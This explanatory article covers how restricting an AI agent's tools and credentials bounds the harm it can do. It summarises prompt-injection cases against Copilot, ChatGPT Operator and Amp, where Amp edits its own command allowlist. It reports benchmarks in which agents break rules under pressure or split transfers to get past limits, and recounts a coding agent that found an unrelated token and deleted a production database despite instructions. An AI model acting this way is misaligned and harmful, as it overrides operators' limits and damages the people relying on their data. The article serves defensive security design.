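# How restricting an AI agent's tools and credentials limits the harm it can do

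## Why an agent's access limits the harm it can do

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses the next step. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that reads a file, sends an email or issues a refund. Companies use agents for programming, correspondence and office work, increasingly for long periods and without a person approving each step. The tools that make an agent useful also let it do damage, such as deleting records that someone needed, paying the wrong account or sending a private document to a stranger.

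People who build agents try to prevent such harm by training and instructing the model and by restricting what the agent can access. A model that has learned not to delete records may still sometimes do so, but an agent with no means of deleting them cannot, however badly the model behaves. Computer security relied on such restrictions long before language models existed, and most of its vocabulary applies to agents, though not all of its assumptions do.

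### One turn of the loop

A harness is the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. The list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. For example, the shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it produces a request, the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another request.

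Take a customer-service agent that has a refund tool. A customer complains about a lost parcel, and the model outputs a structured request that names the refund tool, an order number and an amount of $60. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the request and either runs the refund function or refuses. If the function runs, it contacts the payment company and presents a credential, a secret or token that another system accepts as proof of authority to act. The payment company checks the credential and pays. The model then receives a line of text reporting the outcome.

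So the refund needs a function that can issue it, a harness that runs the function and a payment company that accepts the credential. The operator, meaning the person or firm that deploys the agent, can take away any of these. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes two kinds of deny rule in the harness. A rule that denies a tool by name removes the tool from the model's context. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks particular calls when the model requests them. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that require a person's approval, then allow rules, so a broad denial overrides any narrower permission. If the payment company refuses the credential, its own server rejects the call, even if the harness has a bug or is misconfigured.

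Some tools run on the model provider's servers instead of the operator's. For web search and a few others, Anthropic executes the function and returns the result to the model. The operator's application takes no part in the individual calls, so the operator's main decision is whether to enable the tool.

### Rules in the prompt and limits outside the model

The operator could instead write "never refund more than $50" in the prompt. The model receives that instruction as text, along with the customer's complaint, and it makes some outputs more likely than others. Nothing checks the output against the instruction afterwards, so if the model requests a $60 refund, the harness runs the function and the customer gets $60. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what Claude Code allows.

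Codex's harness runs shell commands inside a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, and adds a message to the prompt that describes the sandbox to the model. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside programs, which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, run without the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. Changing or deleting the message would neither remove the sandbox nor extend it to these other tools. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe limits of this sort, which the operating system enforces, as ones that "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

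Training a model is more like writing a rule in its prompt than running it in a sandbox. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. The paper gives the example of a check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can search for the inputs that make the check fail and use them. This matters less where nobody is searching, but anyone who can write an email or a web page can try to attack an agent that reads them.

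### Where harmful requests come from

In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads text, such as an email or a web page, and follows it as if it were an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker sent the victim an email containing a hidden prompt. When the victim asked Copilot to summarise the email, Copilot followed the prompt. It searched for sensitive information, encoded what it found and embedded the result in a harmless-looking link. When the victim clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

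An agent can't simply ignore all instructions in the material it reads, because it depends on some of them. It learns how to use an unfamiliar tool by reading the tool's documentation, and it may discover from one web page that it needs to consult another. Ignoring instructions also wouldn't be quite enough, because a model that acts on data has to let the data affect its output. For example, a misleading example in a tool's description can lead the model to fill in the wrong arguments without obeying any command. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that reliably separating instructions from data would stop a large share of injections but probably not all.

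Harmful requests can also arise without an attacker. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models everyday assignments from a well-meaning user in simulated organisations. Across 97 scenarios, the agent could meet its goal in full only by breaking a rule, for instance by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. No colleague was available to grant an exception, so to comply, the agent had to stop and report. When the user stated the rule in the instruction, agents broke it in 4.7 per cent of runs. When the rule appeared only in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2 per cent. When the harness pressed the agent to finish the job, these rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent.

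Under that pressure, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in the model's context, so the agents had mostly not overlooked it. Violation rates in the same condition ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. The designers built a conflict into each of these tasks, so the figures indicate how models resolve such conflicts, but they are little help in estimating how often conflicts arise in ordinary work.

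The simulated tools accepted the forbidden actions because the researchers wanted to see what the agents would do. A payment system that rejected any payment without two signatures would have prevented that violation by all 12 models, even if an injected instruction had prompted it. But the system would have had to reject such payments on every route, including emergency ones. Lee and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of 178 violations, and the most common path (52 cases) was an emergency option that the agent took after the normal procedure had blocked it.

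### Least privilege

The standard advice on how much access to give a program comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles. Under one of them, least privilege, a program or user should have only the access its task needs. The main benefit they claim for it, that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", does not depend on anyone being malicious. In one of their examples, an airline's booking clerks can make and cancel reservations but cannot print a list of everyone on a flight. The airline may trust its clerks but still want to be sure that a police request for a passenger list reaches a manager of the right rank.

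Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles apply directly to the harness. They advise designers to start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. They also require the system to check that every access is authorized. For an agent, this means a short list of allowed tools rather than a long list of forbidden ones, and a harness that no tool call can bypass.

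### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Least privilege is awkward to apply on most computers because programs run with ambient authority. A program needs only to name a file and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow it based on the account the program runs under. A text editor can therefore open every document its user can open, not just the one being edited. Likewise, a coding agent that a developer runs under her own account without a sandbox can open every file she can.

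Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also modified the compiler to record usage statistics in a system directory, and had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

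Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which to use for each file. He observed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the extra permission. He favoured using capabilities, tokens that both identify an object and authorise their holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already holding one.

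Agents have much the same problem. In another case that Christodorescu and colleagues report, an attacker planted text on a GitHub page where programmers discuss software faults. ChatGPT Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, read the page and followed the text to a site the attacker controlled. It then opened the settings page of a different site, where the user was already logged in, copied the user's personal details and pasted them into the attacker's page. The attacker had no access to the account, but the agent did through the user's open session.

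Hardy's remedy applies only partly to AI agents. A harness can give an agent a token for one order instead of access to the whole payment system. But the compiler's code handled statistics and debugging output in separate places, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model processes everything in its prompt together. Christodorescu and colleagues write that, for now, one can only assume that all the inputs affect the output. If a model holds two capabilities, text from a stranger may lead it to use either, so it matters which ones it holds at the same time.

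### Needs that nobody knows in advance

A bigger obstacle to least privilege for agents is that it is hard to specify what a task needs. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for, so they can list the permissions it requires before anyone installs it, and others can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed code of that kind, only a request in ordinary language, so nobody can list the permissions for a task until the user makes the request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. (GitLab hosts software projects, and an issue is a numbered report or task.) The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and needs no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session.

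The user may then ask for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The harness could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from the new request alone, which is safe but loses everything the agent has learned. The harness could instead keep the context and adjust the permissions, but any text from strangers still in the context could influence the adjustment.

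Operators mostly give an agent the same access to tools for every task, whether the task needs it or not. OpenAI's documentation, which Christodorescu and colleagues cite, advises users to enable only the connectors that a task requires, but this leaves that choice to people who may know little about security. Researchers have also built systems in which a language model reads the task and writes the permissions. The harness enforces those permissions strictly, but the model can make the same kinds of mistakes in writing them as it makes in other outputs.

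### Impossible actions and measured rates

An operator might claim that an agent cannot issue refunds, or that it issued an improper refund in 3 per cent of trials. These claims rest on different evidence and can be wrong for different reasons, although people tend to treat them as stronger and weaker versions of the same claim.

The claim that an agent cannot do something is based on examining its tools, its credentials and the systems that enforce its limits. The claim covers every output the model might produce, including ones nobody has imagined, and still applies if the model is replaced. But a single overlooked route makes it false, so the examination has to be complete, which takes a systematic search through the sequences of calls that the tools permit. For example, Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had a list of commands it could run without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues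 recount how an injected prompt could make Amp edit the settings file that held the list, and so change its own limits.

A measured rate of misbehaviour applies only to the model and conditions tested. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports that several models, tested in simulated economic settings, broke explicit rules at rates from 2.7 to 54.6 per cent. GLM-5 had the lowest rate but violated privacy constraints in 41.7 per cent of cases, so a good result on one kind of harm did not predict a good result on another. Each new model needs new trials. Even if a model breaks no rules in them, a finite number of trials cannot show that its true rate is zero, and it may behave differently on inputs the trials did not cover.

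An agent can be prone to attempting prohibited actions and still lack the access to complete them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, under rules about financial transfers. The model refused a prohibited request when it had no tools, but when it had tools and the same prompt, it split the sum into two transfers of $1,000 and requested both. In one group of 100 trials, it attempted prohibited calls 82 per cent of the time, and the environment blocked some of those attempts. Blocking can also change what a model does next. In the experiments in *AgentLTL* (2026), a warning followed each blocked call, and for rules about the order and number of calls, the models repeated the same call on the next turn in fewer than 1.1 per cent of cases. An operator needs to know such rates before deciding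 whether to lift a restriction, but while the restriction holds on every route to the payment system, no transfer goes through, however often the model tries.

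## Working out which harms a set of tools allows

An operator who claims that an agent cannot cause a particular harm needs a method for finding every way the agent could cause it, including ways nobody intended. In Amp's case, someone who checked only the list of approved commands would have missed that the agent could edit the list.

### The search step by step

The operator can carry out the search in four steps:

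1. List every tool the agent can call and every credential those tools carry.
2. Write down the effects the agent could produce with each item, and with several items together.
3. Add whatever those effects bring within the agent's reach, such as a password in a file it can read, another agent that reads what it writes, or a scheduled job it can edit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the longer list until a round adds nothing.

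A coding agent might be able to read and write files in one project folder and run the project's tests. The tests are files in that folder, so the agent can run any code by writing it into a test. The folder also contains a settings file with a database password. If the test machine can connect to the database, the next round of analysis adds everything the password permits. If that includes adding rows to a table of jobs that a scheduler runs every night under an administrator's account, a further round adds everything the administrator can do, which gives the agent access to the whole server.

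*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports that routes like these are common in cloud-hosted agents. Many software teams use automated pipelines to build, test and release their code. An agent in a tight sandbox may still be able to start a pipeline, which runs elsewhere with production credentials. The agent can often read the pipeline's log, which may contain access tokens. Goel tested an agent built on GPT-5.1 that could read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. In one scenario the agent's environment contained secrets, and in another a pipeline script sent secrets out. Without any mitigation, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs of each. Ten runs of a scenario designed to expose a weakness are weak evidence of how often this happens at work, but they show that an agent can take these routes without exploiting any software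 fault.

### The method in symbols

Let P be the set of permissions the operator grants. For any set of permissions X, let E(X) be the effects that an agent holding all of X could produce by some sequence of calls, and let N(X) be the further permissions those effects would give it. The search starts from P₀ = P and computes

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∪ N(Pₙ)

until a round adds nothing, so that Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ. Call this final set P\*. The reachable effects are R(P) = E(P\*). A harm class H is excluded by design if no effect in R(P) produces it.

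If there are finitely many things to reach, the search must end, because every round except the last adds at least one. Extra permissions can enlarge E and N but never shrink them, so if Q contains every permission in P, then R(Q) contains every effect in R(P). So when an operator removes a tool, every effect already ruled out stays ruled out. After adding a tool, the operator has to rerun the search on the whole set, because two tools that are harmless separately can do harm together.

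The model does not appear in the formula, so a call it would make once in a million runs counts the same as one it makes every day. As a result, R(P) usually contains many effects that will never occur. The search identifies possible effects but does not estimate how likely they are.

### What the exclusion assumes

The result depends on four assumptions. One is that the inventory is complete, which may no longer be true a month after someone writes it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, points out that an update may add a write action to a connector that could previously only read. It advises companies to record the expected effect of each capability and to block newly exposed actions until the responsible person has reviewed them.

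Another assumption is that something outside the model enforces the limits. If only a sentence in the prompt prevents a $60 refund, that refund belongs in R(P).

The enforcement also has to be correct. Suppose a payment service allows 20 refunds a day and checks the count before each one. If two requests arrive together when the count is 19, a badly written check may read 19 both times and allow both. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and testing it with both normal use and attempts to bypass it.

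Finally, the list must include every way the agent can act through people or other systems. An agent that can only write notes can't delete anything itself, but a clerk who reads the notes, or a program that scans them for instructions, may be able to. Programs can be listed like any other item, but people are harder to list because what they will do depends on what the agent tells them.

### Three measures of an agent's reach

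OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can bring about before an independent person or system has to make a further decision.

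OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. The agent can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one by itself. But it has still read the records, and approval doesn't stop it from disclosing their contents through another permitted path. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data the agent reads and the ways it can send data out.

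In the notation above, the reachable surface corresponds roughly to P\*, and the effective blast radius to the harms that R(P) can produce. The match is loose because elsewhere in the guide OpenAI defines the effective blast radius as the "plausible" scope and severity of the remaining harm. Unlike R(P), that definition leaves room for a judgement about likelihood. To claim that a harm is excluded, an operator would have to count the implausible effects too.

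Working out the largest effect a tool can complete requires a full description of its effects. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the agent's work can continue. The supplier may be on the approved list and the price may be within the limit, but the renewal also commits the company to a contract. An inventory that described the tool as "pays approved suppliers up to a limit" would leave out the contract.

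### A support agent

An online shop might use an agent to answer its customers. The agent can search the shop's help pages, read one customer's record, draft a reply for staff to check and send, and make up to 20 refunds a day of at most $50 each. In this example, the harness uses the customer's login to select the record, the payment service enforces both refund limits, and refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.

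If a shop's agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day, each of up to $50, the most it can lose in refunds is $1,000 a day. That limit holds even if every refund is wrong and an attacker wrote every complaint. But if the shop runs ten copies of the agent and counts each copy's refunds separately, the limit rises to $10,000 a day. Even with one shared count, the loss could reach $30,000 if nobody checks the refunds for 30 days.

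The table gives the result for five harm classes, first with these tools and then with a tool that can send any text to any email address. It counts only direct effects. Anything a person does because of what the agent wrote is counted under manipulation.

| Harm class | Original tools | With the email tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Excluded: no tool removes or changes a record | No change |
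| Payment | Up to $1,000 a day in refunds | No change |
| Disclosure | Private details in a draft, if staff send it without noticing | Any record the agent reads, to any address, with no check |
| Disruption | Refunds used up for the day; a queue full of useless drafts | Also floods of email, which may get the shop's address blocked as spam |
| Manipulation | Staff who read the drafts, and customers who receive approved replies | Anyone with an email address, with no check |

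Three of the five rows change, and the change in disclosure is the most serious. The agent still reads one record at a time, but over a day it may read the record of every customer it serves, and it could forward all those records. The maximum completed effect used to be $1,000 of refunds, which the shop can measure and perhaps recover, but it now also includes an irreversible leak of customer data.

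The deletion row stays the same only if no system at the shop acts on incoming email. If the shop has a system that automatically closes accounts in response to emailed requests, the agent could use the email tool to have an account deleted. A tool that could read an inbox as well as send from it would allow far more harm. If the agent could also open web pages, it could request a password reset on any website where the shop has registered that inbox's address, open the emailed link and log in.

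Some of the original cells also depend on details of how the tools are set up. If the model could supply the customer number itself, the agent could read the whole customer database one record at a time. If an outside company hosted the search of the help pages, every search would send that company text that could include part of a record.

The shop could limit the damage by having the mail server send only to the address in the customer's record. The agent cannot change that address, so it could no longer email one customer's details to a stranger. It could still give the customer false information that no employee had checked.

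### Starting from what people could lose

The five harm classes in the table were given in advance, but an operator has to find the ones that matter for a particular agent. Safety engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from fields such as aviation that looks for accidents arising from interactions between parts that each work as intended. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents.

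In one example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes can list events, update them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues about the appointment in the email explaining why. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

The analyst first lists everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, such as the others invited to a meeting. The analyst then asks what each of them values and how they could lose it. The user could lose privacy, and the others, who value prompt notice, could get it late. The analyst works out which behaviours would cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes requirements. For example, the calendar agent's emails must not reveal private reasons for a change without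 the user's permission, and everyone invited must hear about a change promptly.

The search for reachable effects would find the disclosure problem, because an agent that can list events and send email can disclose events. It would miss the problem of late notice, which results from the agent failing to act, and taking tools away cannot prevent that. Removing the email tool would prevent disclosure by email, but it would also guarantee that nobody heard about the change.

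Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules precise enough for software to check before each tool call. Only people invited to an event may see its details, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. After every update, the agent must immediately send one email to each person invited. A rule can block a flow of data, require a step, allow a step without confirmation, or require the user to confirm it. The strictest version would forbid the agent from sending any email after it had listed events. A looser version would hide unrelated events from the model before it wrote the email.

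To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify people. This result applies only to the model, and only to sequences up to the chosen length. It also assumes that each tool correctly labels its data as private or public. The Model Context Protocol does not require such labels, though they propose that it should. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

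### Why no procedure works for every system

The calendar agent has three tools and the support agent has four, so a careful person can do the search by hand. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can do this search for every system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" describes a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A command changes the table by checking whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carrying out a fixed series of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in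 a cell that did not contain it before. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

The proof shows that a system of permissions can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a list of rules. Harrison and colleagues represented each square of the tape by a subject that owns the subject for the next square. They represented the symbol in a square, and the machine's current state, by rights that a subject holds over itself. Each rule became one or two commands, and when the machine needed more tape, a command created another subject. A chosen right then leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, so no procedure can determine whether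 a right can leak in every system of permissions.

Real computers have limited memory, so they can create only a limited number of subjects. Safety can then be decided in principle, but deciding it may take too long. Harrison and colleagues showed that without commands that create things, deciding safety is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The known methods for the hardest of these problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one step, though Harrison and colleagues thought such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the 1976 account of how hard this one-step case is.

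An operator may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues noted this and suggested looking for restricted kinds of system in which the question is easier. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a method for one of them, the take-grant model. The model is a graph in which arrows carry rights, and only four rules can change it. A subject with the "take" right over something can copy any rights that thing holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over something can pass its own rights to it. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights. A program can check from the pattern of arrows whether a right can spread from one point to another. The check takes time proportional to the size of the graph, however many new objects the subjects might create.

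Both kinds of arrow occur in agent systems. A file containing a token works like a "take" arrow, because whoever reads the file gains the token's rights. An agent that can hand its token to another agent has a "grant" arrow. But the four rules have no conditions, so they cannot represent a refund that needs a supervisor's approval. They also track only rights, not copies of information. If an agent reads a record and types the contents into an email, the recipient gets the information without having a right to the record. Later work on the model added rules for this kind of copying. The textbook *Access Control Systems* describes information flow in the model as a generalisation of transitive closure (following the links in a graph until they lead nowhere new).

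The four-step search also follows links until nothing new appears. It finishes because it works from a finite list and never removes anything from it, but this makes it less accurate. The operator enters all the scripts or agents that an agent could create as a single item, with all the access their creator could give them. The search also counts permissions that would expire before the agent could use them. It may therefore report a harm that no real sequence of calls could produce, but when it reports that a harm is excluded, the exclusion holds under the four assumptions.

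The owner of a file can always give others access to it, so a test that includes the owner will always find a leak. For this reason, Harrison and colleagues advised in 1976 that trusted subjects be removed from the table before running the test. An operator does the same when they leave the system's administrator out of the search because she could grant the agent anything. This is reasonable with ordinary software, but an agent can write to the administrator and ask for access. If she might agree, the search should include her.

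### Permissions spread over several agents

A company may check each of its agents and find nothing wrong, even though together they can do something that none of them can do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such cases before deployment.

The method uses a graph with an arrow from agent A to agent B if A can write to something that B reads. If two agents can message each other directly, the arrows go both ways, because even an agent that only takes orders sends back results, and those may contain an injected instruction. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. This is the third step of the search, where what is newly reached is other agents. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that reads the support agent's drafts and can close accounts. A draft could lead the second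 agent to close the wrong account, so deletion would no longer be ruled out for the support agent.

In a large company almost every agent may be connected to every other, so Parisel keeps only the arrows that join distant parts of the organisation. The distance between two actions is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the company's organisation chart, of the smallest unit containing both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering both belong to operations, which is one level below the top. With F at 1.75, a finance action and an engineering action are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart. Actions in operations and in the corporate division have only the whole company in common, so they are 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 apart. The security team chooses how long an arrow must be to count (0.21875 in the example)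 and how widely one agent's effective autonomy may stretch (0.5).

In one case, one agent requests a release and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent writes evidence to a queue, and the deciding agent reads it. The requesting agent's own actions are at most about 0.05 apart. Including the deciding agent's actions raises this maximum to about 0.22, well within the limit of 0.5, so both agents pass. But the requesting agent can influence the decision that controls its own access. Parisel uses a separate check to find pairs of agents in which one approves the other's access and either can influence the other.

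The method is better for suggesting where to look for harms than for ruling them out. It drops short arrows by design. In the example, the deciding agent can also influence the requesting agent through a shared queue, but that arrow is too short to count. To rule out a harm, an operator would have to set the threshold to zero and keep every arrow. The distances also ignore what an action does, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. The sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss or interrupted service, and the graph ignores the order of events. Parisel lists all of these limitations and leaves it to later work to determine how many of the warnings would be right.

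### What Singapore asks organisations to bound

Some of this reasoning appears in official guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before they deploy it.

The assessment separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. Severity depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether anyone can reverse those actions. Likelihood depends on factors such as how freely the agent plans its own work, how complex the task is, and how much untrusted material it reads. The search for reachable effects helps in judging severity but barely helps in judging likelihood.

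IMDA then asks organisations to consider giving the agent only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and restricting what it can affect, for instance by cutting off its network access and having a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Its authority should normally expire, should not be transferable to others, and should not exceed that of the person it acts for. In the take-grant model, making authority non-transferable removes the "grant" arrows.

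IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written in a prompt, and uses the phrase "bound by design". It also says that some risk will always remain and that the organisation has to decide whether to accept it. These positions are compatible because an operator can rule out deletion completely and still have to accept some risk of disclosure.

In one of the framework's company case studies, Terminal 3, a data-protection firm in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only meaningless reference numbers and general reasons for any problem. According to the case study, the risk of leaking the data from the agent's context "is eliminated by design". This claim is fair if the hardware works and the general reasons reveal nothing private, because the agent never receives the data. The head of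 personnel also sets a limit on the total transfer before each run.

Dayos, which sells business automation, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer. These include password resets and access requests, because Dayos considers them fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to security settings and permissions.

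The four-step search would treat them differently. A password reset for the wrong person gives that person access to an account. If the agent can grant access, the next round of the search should include whatever access it can grant. Dayos can cancel the access once a reviewer notices the mistake, but by then someone may have had up to two weeks to copy the files.

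## How the scope of a credential sets the size of the harm

How much harm an agent can do with a tool depends on the credential it has as well as the tool itself. For example, an agent might have a tool that sends web requests to Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. Without a credential, the agent can read Railway's public pages. With a credential for a test system, it can wreck that system, and with the account owner's credential, it can delete every database in the account. The tool name, description and arguments given to the model are the same in all three cases.

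Many credentials are bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for anyone who sends them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a service receiving a fixed key of this kind cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. The service can only check what the token permits. The token's scope, meaning the operations and resources it is valid for, therefore sets the limit on the harm.

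### What each limit removes

Limiting the operations a credential allows can rule out an entire kind of harm. If a token can read orders but not change them, nobody can use it to delete an order, though anyone who holds it can still disclose every order it covers. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, offers separate permissions for evaluating, reading and writing in its Flagship service. Customers can also restrict a token to one app, to certain network addresses or to a fixed lifetime.

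A limit on resources restricts how much those operations can affect. Developers usually test changes in a staging environment, separate from the production environment that customers use. A token that works only in staging cannot harm production, even if it permits every operation. For a tool that sends email, the resource to limit is the recipient's address, and Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission such as "email.send" does not restrict it.

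Tokens can also name the system that should accept them. If a calendar token works only at the calendar service, someone who steals it cannot use it to read the victim's email. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires this naming in its authorisation scheme.

A short lifetime protects against misuse of tokens that people lose, leak or forget. It does little to stop an agent from misusing a token that is still valid, since a program can do a great deal in five minutes.

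Limits on rate and amount slow the buildup of small harms, as with the shop's refunds, but the possible total keeps growing while the token is valid. Rate limits don't prevent a single large action. According to Railway's *Public API*, customers on its Pro plan can make 10,000 requests an hour, and deleting a database takes only one request.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment.

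The agent found that a credential did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to call the volumeDelete operation, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the newest other backup he could find was three months old.

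The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The model had been instructed not to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own earlier output is weak evidence of what caused that output. The deletion request is better documented because Railway also published it.

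Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's unrestricted access. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers could choose a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, down to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious when customers created tokens, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

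By this account, Crane was wrong that tokens could not be restricted by environment. But he seems to have been right that he could not create one just for domains, because Railway's documentation does not describe any of the three kinds of token as limited to particular operations. In a thread that mariocodesforfun started on Railway's help forum, another customer had asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents.

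Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS got back. When Crane wrote his first post, about 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored the three-month-old backup, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Techzine's report that the data from recent months "could not be fully recovered" matches that stage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) then quoted a post by Crane, dated 27 April, announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Good Morning America reported that Crane later said this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in, which the chief executive confirmed. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Both parties therefore agree that the data came back, but the claim that all of it did comes from Railway.

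PocketOS could not have counted on this. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same operation. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through Railway's website. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site backups for events such as hardware failure, but the employee did not offer them to that customer in the reply.

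### Prevention and recovery

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour period, during which a customer can restore deleted data, to deletions requested by software. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) calls this a soft delete. The table compares this change with others that PocketOS or Railway could have made.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Token valid only for domain operations | Excludes deletion with this token, though the agent could still have removed domains |
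| Token valid only in staging | Excludes it, but the token could not have managed production domains |
| Token valid only in production | None, since the deleted volume was in production |
| Token that expires after an hour | Excludes it unless someone had just issued the token |
| No Railway credential within the agent's reach | Excludes it |
| Approval from a person, by a route the agent cannot use | Prevents it unless the person approves |
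| Limit on requests per hour | None |
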